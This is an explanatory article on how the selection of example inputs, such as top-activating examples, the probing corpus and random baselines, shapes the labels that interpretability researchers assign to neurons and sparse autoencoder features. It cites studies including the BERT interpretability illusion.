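# How the choice of example inputs shapes what researchers believe a feature means

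## Features, example inputs and the labels drawn from them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers it computes along the way. A large model computes millions of these for every input. Much of the field's work is describing them one at a time in a few ordinary words, such as "Arabic script" or "curved lines". Researchers can't get a description from the number alone, so they usually look at a few inputs for which it was high and name what those inputs share. The choice of inputs is often a software default, and a different choice can lead researchers to describe the same number differently.

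A *feature* is any single internal quantity that someone wants to label, and its *activation* is its value on a given input, image patch or token (a word or part of one). The simplest feature is a neuron, one unit in one layer of the network. Many image networks apply the same detector at every position in the picture, so *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on what vision models respond to, distinguishes the neuron at one position from the channel, which is all the copies together. A weighted sum of neurons, or "direction", can also be a feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows a feature to be any function that takes an input and returns one number, which covers all of these.

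Many neurons are hard to label because they are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several neurons.

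A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If **a**(x) is the list of neuron activations on input x, the SAE approximates it as

**a**(x) ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) **d**ᵢ

where **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of SAE feature i, which is zero for nearly every i on any one input. Bricken and colleagues rewrote 512 neurons as 4,096 features in this way, and one of the 4,096 fires on Arabic script. Among the neurons themselves Arabic is close to invisible. When the researchers searched the twenty strongest examples of each neuron for it, they found a single neuron with a single Arabic example.

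Training an SAE to reconstruct activations with few features doesn't label those features, so researchers have to work out what they mean afterwards. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use the network's weights, rather than example inputs, to compute which words activate a feature and which words it promotes. In two Gemma-2 language models, about a quarter of the SAE features promoted a coherent cluster of words, by thresholds that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting features by hand. Most researchers rely on examples instead, and they have few alternatives for features that don't correspond to a particular word.

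### The labeling pipeline

People can write the labels themselves. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three annotators for each of some 20,000 features looked at fifteen images with the responsive regions marked and wrote down what the regions had in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. The person or model that writes the label is called the *explainer*. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) illustrate the usual order of steps with a real SAE feature related to going back.

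The researchers first ran a language model over a *probing dataset*, the collection of inputs that supplies the examples, and recorded the activation of every feature at every token. Their dataset was a sample of 10 million tokens, split into stretches of 256. The choice of dataset limits which features anyone can label, because a feature that never activates on it has no examples. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never activated on that sample. On text closer to the SAE's own training data, the share fell to 1%.

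The researchers then selected forty *exemplars* for each feature, the inputs shown to the explainer. Each was 32 tokens long and contained at least one token on which the feature fired. For the feature in question, the exemplars included "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", along with a sentence about the term "regression". The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received exemplars of this kind with the firing tokens highlighted and their activations listed. Its label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position".

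The last step is to score the label on other inputs. A model given only the label judged which snippets would activate the feature, with unrelated material such as frozen pizzas and snacks mixed in among the genuine cases. The *detection score* measures how well the model separates the two. For the older and more demanding *simulation score*, introduced by Bills and colleagues, a model predicts from the label how strongly the feature activates at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Both scores depend on the test inputs as well as the label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that a feature's scores shift with the text corpus and even with the random draw of examples.

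A label can pass such a test and still be too broad. The label "verbs of motion" would also distinguish text about a forced retreat from text about a frozen pizza. To find out whether the feature responds to going back or to movement in general, researchers would have to test it on phrases like "pressed ahead" and "moved on".

### From a few inputs to every input

The difficulty has a simple formal statement. Write X for the set of all possible inputs. A feature is a function f that assigns a number f(x) to every x in X, and the probing dataset D is a finite part of X. A selection rule R takes f and D and returns a small set of exemplars, S = R(f, D), typically a few dozen at most. The explainer sees S, usually with the activations, and writes a label t. Anyone who reads t can then guess how strongly the feature would activate on an input they have never tried; call that guess g_t(x). To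 treat t as the meaning of the feature is to assert that

g_t(x) ≈ f(x) for every x in X,

although the explainer had evidence only for the x in S.

Many labels fit the example set S equally well but differ on other inputs, and the rule for selecting S determines which labels remain possible. A toy case that Oikarinen and colleagues devised to compare scores also illustrates this. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on the first three. If the examples are the two dogs, then "dog", "pet" and "animal" all fit. Adding the cat eliminates "dog". More pictures of pets cannot eliminate "animal", because the explainer would need to see an animal on which the neuron does not fire, such as the bear or the flamingo.

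A researcher can compute f on the whole of D and compare the label with the result, but cannot do the same for X. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels outside D using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian written in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Karne took SAE features that fired on an English sentence and also on a reworded Russian version of it, and whose published labels described content rather than wording or language. If those labels were right without qualification, the features should fire on the Serbian versions too. The features failed to fire on the Serbian up to four times as often as on an English rewording, and failed more often on Cyrillic than on Latin, although the two Serbian versions differ only in script.

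An *interpretability illusion* is a clear pattern in a feature's exemplars that fails to describe the feature's behavior on other inputs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues introduced the term in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), after they found that neurons in the language model BERT showed different patterns in different datasets.

Researchers use several rules to select example inputs. The most common takes the *top-activating examples*, the k inputs in D on which the activation is highest. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 examples through the model and showed the explainer the top twenty for each neuron. *Range sampling* draws from several levels of activation, and a related practice picks at random from all the inputs on which the feature fires. Researchers also mix top-activating examples with range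 sampling. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quartile of the nonzero activations.

Ranking by *relevance* orders inputs by how much the feature's firing contributed to the model's output on each input, rather than by how strongly the feature fired. An input therefore moves down the list if its activation is high but the rest of the network doesn't use it.

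Synthesized exemplars need not come from D. The procedure in *Feature Visualization* starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the feature's activation. Its appeal is that everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph also contains things that just happen to appear alongside the cause.

A *near miss* is an input that resembles the exemplars but on which the feature stays inactive or weak. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes a neuron that fires on grass near animals, so a meadow without animals would be a near miss. For text, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* collects passages that activate a similar feature but not the one under study, and uses them only to test labels, not to write them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the explainer that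 writes its labels ten activating documents and ten non-activating ones, though the non-activating documents are not necessarily near misses.

### Three claims in one label

The label "Arabic script" is only a noun phrase, so a reader may take it to mean that Arabic script activates the feature, that other text does not activate it, or that the feature makes the model write Arabic. Bricken and colleagues tested all three readings on their Arabic feature, using a score for how likely each token was to belong to Arabic text.

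The feature does activate on Arabic script, but not always. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired instead. When the model splits one Arabic character into two tokens, the feature typically fires only on the second. These gaps concern the feature's *sensitivity*, which is how reliably it activates on inputs that share the meaning of its exemplars.

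How specific the feature is to Arabic script depends on how strong an activation must be to count as firing. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The Arabic share is 25% among the feature's weakest activations and 98% among activations above 5. A researcher who looked only at the strongest examples would see almost nothing but Arabic and have no reason to suspect that the feature also fires on other text.

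The researchers tested the feature's effect on the output by changing its activation. Setting the activation to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also held it at its maximum while the model continued a list of the numbers from one to ten, and the continuations changed as one would expect from the label.

A feature's label can be too broad or too narrow, and inputs that activate the feature give direct evidence only of the second error. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, gives the example of an SAE feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad because it covers many sentences on which the feature does not fire. The label "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because the feature also fires after "won't". An activating input containing "won't stop" shows that the narrow label is wrong, but no activating input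 can show that the broad label is wrong, because every one contains "stop". This holds whichever part of the activation range the inputs come from. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) argues that overly broad labels become a more severe problem as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

Even complete evidence about what activates a feature does not show how the feature affects the model's output. OpenAI's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. A feature's effect on the output can also be clear when its inputs are hard to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that causes the model to output words related to reputation, but they found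 no simple description of the inputs that activate it, and the label written from those inputs got a detection score of only 0.6.

Liu and Deng trace the separation to the SAE's structure, in which one set of weights (the encoder) determines when a feature activates and another (the decoder) determines what it adds to the model's computation. They tested the decoder by removing features whose decoder weights pointed to a coherent set of output words. Removing one of these features changed the model's score for the predicted word more than removing a feature of matched size that activated at the same position in 88 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer.

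In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the labels that GPT-4 wrote from exemplars in the work of Bills and colleagues. They checked whether each neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the labelled concept, and whether it carries that concept's influence on the output. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test, and on the second the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

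## Labeling from the strongest activations

Top-activating examples are still the usual evidence for a label, and they were the source of the GPT-4 labels in which Huang and colleagues found so many errors. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used such examples to find which neurons in image models respond to a single visual feature. They ran 50,000 generated images through a model, averaged each neuron's activation over all the patches of each image, and kept the 20 images with the highest average for each neuron. They gave GPT-5.4 these images in a grid, each beside a heat map of where the neuron had fired. GPT-5.4 decided whether one visual feature explained all 20 images and described it.

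Nearly all labeling from top examples follows these steps: rank the inputs, keep the top k, mark the active part of each and ask what the examples have in common. Each step involves a choice that can change the label.

### One number per input

A feature has an activation at every token of a text or patch of an image, so researchers need a rule that reduces these to one number. Write a_p(x) for the activation at position p of input x. Two common rules are the maximum and the sum:

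M(x) = max_p a_p(x)

S(x) = Σ_p a_p(x)

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) considers both the maximum and the sum. The maximum favors inputs with strong evidence in one place, while the sum favors inputs with evidence spread over many places. If two images of four patches each have activations 9, 0, 0, 0 and 3, 3, 3, 3, the maximum ranks the first higher (9 against 3) and the sum ranks the second higher (12 against 9). For a feature that responds to fur, the sum would tend to select close-ups filled with fur, while the maximum could just as well select a street scene with one small dog.

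Ranking inputs by mean activation, as Dravid and colleagues did, gives the same order as ranking by the sum if all inputs are the same size. Otherwise, the sum also favors longer inputs. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) ranked whole tracks by mean activation because one token of their music model covers only about 20 milliseconds, too little for a listener to interpret. But a feature for something brief, such as a cymbal crash, gets a low mean even on a track where it fires strongly.

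Researchers who work with text often rank inputs by their maximum activation. They also have to decide how to handle sign, because neurons in some language models take both positive and negative values. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected the inputs with the highest and lowest activations for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron's highest inputs mention the eastern Sierra and the East Coast, while its lowest mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. An explainer that saw only the highest inputs would have missed the neuron's response to the Pacific Northwest.

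### How many inputs, and how much of each

Recent pipelines tend to keep between 10 and 25 inputs per feature. Singh and colleagues used 10, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives Claude the top 25. One reason to keep few is the time needed to review them. Singh and colleagues estimated that a person would need about 18 hours just to listen to ten clips for each of some 655 features. But keeping few inputs makes features look simpler than they are. When Dravid and colleagues varied the number of images from 2 to 50, the share of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged to respond to a single visual feature fell as the number rose, and began to level off at around 20. Almost any two images have something in common, so a pattern shared by two is weak evidence of what a neuron responds to.

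A threshold on the activation can replace a fixed number. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which introduced the labeling method MILAN, defines the exemplar set of neuron i as

E_i = { x : f_i(x) > η_i }

where x ranges over all image patches of the size that the neuron can respond to, and η_i is a threshold for that neuron. Nobody can list all such patches, so MILAN in practice takes the 15 images with the greatest activation. It sets η_i at the 0.99 quantile of the neuron's activations and masks out the regions below it. This threshold treats neurons unequally. If a neuron fires at 10% of positions, the threshold discards nine tenths of its firing, and if it fires at fewer than 1%, the threshold discards none.

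*BehaviorBox* (2025) instead sets its cutoff relative to the feature's peak activation. It starts from the 50 words with the highest activations and drops a word only if its activation is in the weakest quarter and at or below 25% of the peak. It ignores features that fire on fewer than ten words.

For text, researchers also choose how much of the surrounding passage to show. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) keeps up to 18 tokens on either side of the token with the strongest activation and marks every stretch that reaches at least 60% of that token's activation. If a feature fires on a closing quotation mark because of who began speaking two paragraphs earlier, the window leaves out the cause, and the explainer can only describe the quotation mark.

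Marking which part of an input activated a neuron can affect the label as much as the choice of input. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o five top images for a neuron, all indoor scenes, and got the label "things related to indoor settings or rooms". When they veiled the parts of each image where the neuron had not fired, the label became "things related to lamps". The veiled furniture and walls were evidence against the broader label, because they were in the images but the neuron had not responded to them.

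### From token lists to marked excerpts

Bills and colleagues introduced the language-model version of this procedure in 2023. They gave GPT-4 the excerpts that most strongly activated a neuron, with each token on its own line followed by a tab and its activation, and asked for a short explanation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) says they used five excerpts, while Atkinson and Feucht say twenty. OpenAI reported that most of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels accounted for most of their neuron's behavior on its strongest inputs, and OpenAI found most of those neurons not very interesting.

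Choi and colleagues found that their explainer had trouble with the list format, so they replaced it with running text in which double braces surround the most active tokens. They also had the explainer write many candidate labels instead of one. Each was based on 10 to 20 top exemplars, and they kept the label that best predicted the neuron's activations on other text. Labeling became much cheaper too. EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

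Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for features in open models, has added evidence about a feature's effect on the output. One of its current prompts gives the explainer 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token itself, and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes. The output tokens help when the inputs are puzzling, but a label such as "Survival" could then describe the feature's inputs, its effect on the output, or both.

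### The case for the top of the list

Most features are inactive on most inputs, so a random sample usually contains little or no evidence about them. Singh and colleagues discarded features that fired in fewer than 1% of tracks. For a feature that fires in exactly 1% of tracks, the chance that none of ten random tracks activates it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Ranking tracks by activation always finds ones that activate the feature, if the dataset contains any.

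High activations also tend to be more specific to one concept. The weakest activations of the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied fell mostly on other text, and an explainer who saw only those might never have thought of Arabic. Neurons also tend to affect a model's predictions more on the inputs that activate them strongly. Oikarinen and Weng switched off the neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how its predictions changed. MILAN's 15 images are 0.03% of the test images but account on average for 0.26% of a neuron's effect, nearly nine times their share.

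Direct comparisons also favor top examples. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote better labels from highly activating excerpts than from random ones. Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on LLaVA 1.5, a model that reads both images and text. For each neuron they took the image-text pairs ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 by activation and had GPT-4o write a label. They then had it write another from five pairs drawn at random from the whole set of 23,000. Their simulation scores, averaged over 800 neurons of each type, were:

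| Neurons that respond to | Label from top pairs | Label from random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Both | 0.235 | 0.175 |

The advantage is large for text neurons and small for visual ones. However, Xu and colleagues scored both labels only on the pairs ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, which fall between the pairs used to produce the top-based label. The scores penalize a label that is too broad within those pairs, because the correlation runs over every token or patch, but they don't measure how well the label fits the other 23,000 or so pairs. A label from random pairs might describe the neuron's ordinary behavior better, and this test could not detect that. The comparison also doesn't show whether the strongest activations are the best place to look among inputs that do activate the neuron, since most random pairs probably activated it weakly or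 not at all.

Dravid and colleagues included inactive images in their check. GPT-5.4 studied a neuron's top 20 images, then had to pick out the next five in rank from a shuffled set that also held five images from the bottom half. It classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so the top images do help predict what else will activate a neuron. But GPT-5.4 still missed three in ten of the activating images, even though they ranked directly below the ones it had studied, and the test left out everything between rank 25 and the bottom half. *Beyond Top Activations* likewise criticizes evaluations by human raters, which typically cover only the highest-activating inputs and give unreliable results.

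### Extreme and typical inputs

Singh and colleagues state the main objection to the method in their own paper. An extreme input, such as the one that activates a feature most strongly, might not resemble the inputs that typically activate it.

Labels based on a neuron's strongest activations can be too narrow. A neuron's activation depends on a weighted sum of many signals from the previous layer, so it tends to peak where several of them coincide. A neuron that responds to dogs might reach its maximum on a picture with a snout, floppy ears and a leash. If the top examples all contain leashes, the explainer may write "dogs on leashes", although the neuron also fires, somewhat less strongly, on dogs without leashes.

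Singh and colleagues respond by using the ten highest tracks instead of the single highest. They argue that a larger set is more likely to be representative, while a much larger one would add noise from weak activations. Using ten tracks protects against one unusual recording, but all ten still come from the top of the distribution. The features they kept activate on 1% to 25% of tracks. In a set of 10,000 tracks, that would be 100 to 2,500 tracks, so the top ten would be the top 10% of activating tracks for the rarest features and the top 0.4% for the most common. If strong and ordinary activations have different causes, adding a few more strong ones will not reveal the difference. Choi and colleagues, who also label from the strongest activations, report that behaviors they want to explain sometimes depend on weaker activations, which their labels may not cover.

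### Several labels for the same examples

Even if the top examples are typical, they rarely determine a single label. For one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the examples that Choi and colleagues display include a legal notice in capitals, a Russian passage about datasets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Their explainer proposed five labels. One, about technical information or official documentation, reasonably summarizes several of the excerpts but scored only 0.01 at predicting the neuron's activations on other text. Another, about stability and reliability, scored 0.08, and a third, about capital letters, especially A and B, scored 0.28. The label that scored 0.86 listed word fragments such as "ab" and "stab", which occur in "NOTABUG" and "stabilito".

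An explainer therefore needs some way to choose among labels that fit. MILAN makes its preference explicit by choosing the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe the exemplars E as d, p(d) is the probability that they would use d for any neuron at all, and λ is 0.2. The second term penalizes stock phrases. It does not always prevent them, and MILAN sometimes settles for labels like "similar color patterns". It can also describe only some of the exemplars: for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes. *NeuronScope* (2026), which also starts from the strongest text segments, blames vague labels on the demand for a single description and allows several per neuron.

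Sometimes the explainer finds no pattern. In one Neuronpedia entry for a feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, the strongest tokens were "Lookout", "alan", "something", "DIAG", "time" twice and "locked" four times, so the ten examples contained only six different tokens. Some pipelines, including that of *SAEVerbalizer*, remove duplicates first to avoid such repetition. The entry's label field contains the explainer's unfinished reasoning instead of a label. The reasoning moves from a specific word plus its expected continuation to declarations and specifications, then breaks off at "Let's reconsider".

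When a language model writes the labels, the wording of the prompt partly determines which label it chooses. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the same top inputs for a neuron under several prompts. The original prompt produced "words related to financial markets and economic conditions", and a revised one produced "prepositions, specifically the preposition 'to'". Both labels can fit, because excerpts about finance can easily all contain the word "to". If the probing dataset contains a lot of financial news, the top excerpts may share that subject even though the neuron does not respond to it.

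## The same feature in different datasets

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues kept a feature fixed and changed only the texts they used to interpret it. They studied BERT, which computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token. To get one vector per sentence, they took the final layer's vector at the marker that opens the input and treated each of its 768 coordinates as a neuron.

The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" looked like a good label. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have seen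 one clear pattern and missed the other two.

### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

To find out how common this was, the researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora and had people look for patterns in sets of ten. Some sets held the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron. Others held the top ten for a random direction, whose weights on the 768 coordinates the researchers picked by chance. If **h**(x) is the vector for sentence x and **v** is the list of weights, the activation is

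f(x) = **h**(x) · **v** = Σⱼ hⱼ(x) vⱼ

For neuron 221, **v** is 1 at position 221 and 0 everywhere else. The remaining sets each held ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not how the researchers had selected it. The table shows how many sets had a pattern according to both annotators, meaning a shared property such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

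| Corpus | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| General Wikipedia | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

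When annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of nearly seven of the ten sentences for both neurons and random directions, compared with five for random sentences. The patterns also changed with the corpus, with each neuron showing an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study gives no confidence intervals, and its samples are small. By a standard formula, 20 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 91%. The study therefore can't establish that neurons and random directions are equally likely to show a pattern. But chance can't explain why both rates are so far above the 14% for random sentences.

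### Why the pattern changes

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the corpora, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the annotators.

Each corpus contains a narrow range of English sentences, and BERT places the sentences from each corpus in a different region of its 768-dimensional space. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only its vector. The sentences in a corpus that most activate a feature therefore lie at the edge of that corpus's region, and they differ from one corpus to another.

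This explains why the pattern changes, but not why there is a pattern at all. Patterns arise because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at any one spot on the edge tend to have something in common. Suppose a model had only two coordinates, x and y, and each row below stood for a tight cluster of sentences:

| Corpus | Subject of the cluster | x | y | 0.8y − 0.6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
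| Quora | Song lyrics | 9 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Quora | Recipes | 5 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Quora | Jobs | 2 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia | Battles | 9 | 2 | −3.8 |
| Wikipedia | Songs | 4 | 1 | −1.6 |
| Wikipedia | Chemistry | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |

The Quora sentences lie in the upper part of the plane and the Wikipedia sentences in the lower part. A neuron whose activation is x ranks song lyrics first on Quora and battles first on Wikipedia, where sentences about songs rank in the middle. The arbitrary direction in the last column ranks jobs first on Quora and chemistry first on Wikipedia. In each case, an annotator would see ten sentences on one subject and could easily write a label.

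In 768 dimensions, a direction's top sentences may not be neighbors, because two sentences can match on one coordinate and differ on all the others. To check, the researchers compared the similarities among each direction's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their ten nearest neighbors in the full space. The two sets overlapped more for directions in which annotators had found a pattern (a mean score of 0.026) than for the others (0.010). The difference was clear for all corpora together (p = 0.0004), but less clear within each of the two Wikipedia corpora (p = 0.090 and 0.064).

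The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the 1% of sentences that lay farthest from the rest, and even when they left out the farthest 10%, so it did not depend on a handful of odd sentences. Among the Quora questions, however, the farthest 1% did fill 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

The six annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. The most cautious reported 0.56 patterns per direction, and the most generous reported 1.6.

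### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A *global concept* has a direction along which it becomes more common, whatever the starting point.
- A *dataset-level concept* has such a direction only inside the region that one corpus occupies.
- A *local concept* is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own.

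In the two-dimensional example, songs are not a global concept along x, because moving from x = 4 to x = 9 within Wikipedia leads away from songs and toward battles. Songs would be a dataset-level concept on Quora if questions about them became steadily more common there as x increased, and a local concept if they only formed the one cluster. The label "song titles" implies a global concept, but the top examples from a single corpus would look much the same whether the concept was global, dataset-level or local.

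To find real directions, the researchers looked beyond the top examples. They divided each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. By chance, 2/5!, or 1.7%, of word-neuron pairs would show a steady trend. Within single corpora, 23% to 30% did, so many neurons do track something. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so BERT has some global directions, but most of the trends held only in some of the corpora.

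The words that most often followed a trend in every dataset were ordinary ones, such as "can", "is" and "are". An annotator reading ten sentences would hardly notice a gradual change in how often "can" occurs. The top examples can also hide a global concept. If a neuron combines ten global concepts, each of its top ten sentences might express a different one, and the annotators would report no pattern.

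### Random directions and random networks

Annotators found patterns in the top examples for 82% of the random directions, although BERT's training gave these directions no meaning and the researchers picked their weights by chance afterward. A pattern in the top examples therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction. It may show only that the model places similar sentences close together. As Shi and colleagues observe, a second corpus can refute a label that holds only in the first, but it can't show whether the direction affects the model's output.

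SAE features face a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two language models while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could adjust only how strong a signal each feature needed to fire and what it then contributed to the reconstruction. On an automated test of feature labels, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90. Shi and colleagues caution that the other parts of the restricted SAEs still learned from real activations. They also cite an experiment on GPT-2 small in which researchers tried to control the model's output by editing a few features, and SAEs with random decoders did markedly worse than fully trained ones.

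All of these comparisons use a trained language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether each feature fired on highlighted tokens. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, but the random networks scored lower for the smallest.

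A random network can yield good labels because it starts from the same vector every time a given word appears, and some trace of the word remains after the random computation that follows. An SAE can therefore find features for single words. In one untrained network, Heap and colleagues found a feature that fired on "papers" and another that fired on "trainers". When they gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, scores fell nearly to chance.

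The researchers measured how far a feature depends on single words by its entropy,

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. H is zero if one token accounts for all of it, and it increases as the activation spreads over more tokens. Features from random networks tended to have lower entropy than those from trained networks, where entropy also rose in later layers. The label "the word *papers*" may be perfectly correct for a random network, but it says nothing about what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, only that an average label score cannot show that they do.

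Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on a model of chess games, where researchers could check the features against a known answer, the actual position on the board. SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from the trained model, compared with 0.01 from a random model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that comparisons of this kind should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper's remedy is to run an interpretability method on the real network and on B randomized ones, and then compute

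p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper demonstrates the test with simple classifiers that predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. The classifiers did better than chance at every layer, but none was statistically distinguishable from classifiers trained on 100 randomized copies of BERT.

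Researchers can randomize all of a network's weights to test whether a result depends on training. They can also apply a random rotation to one layer's activations, which keeps the trained model but replaces every neuron with a random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues in effect made this second comparison, and BERT's neurons did not stand out from random directions. The paper does not require a baseline for exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. By that standard, a researcher can use top examples to suggest a label without a baseline, but needs one before presenting the label as a finding.

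### Broader corpora and domain-specific features

One reply to the BERT study is to draw examples from a more varied dataset. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, took 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. All 50 prompt sets they tabulated drew on at least two parts of the Pile, and most drew on three to five. They also studied only neurons whose output weights match a particular word, such as "go", and expected these to behave more consistently than most. This helps because the match comes from the model's weights and doesn't depend on any corpus. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

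Mixing corpora can hide the problem. In the two-dimensional example, the arbitrary direction gives 5.2 for jobs on Quora and only 1.2 for chemistry on Wikipedia. A combined ranking would show only jobs, and the annotator would never see the Wikipedia examples, which support a different label. This could happen often in BERT. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared corpora in pairs, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a combined top ten would come entirely from one corpus. Ranking each corpus separately avoids this, and is also the natural way to confirm a label on several datasets, as Oikarinen and colleagues advise.

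*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical version of this check. It repeats the labeling on resampled probing datasets and reports a set of possible concepts for each neuron, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the true one. Resampling a single corpus would show how much a label depends on the particular sentences in it, but not what label another kind of text would suggest. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying models through their training, calls for new inputs designed to preserve the supposed mechanism and break the alternatives. For neuron 221, these might be questions about the meaning of songs, reworded to avoid quotation marks and the phrase "meaning behind".

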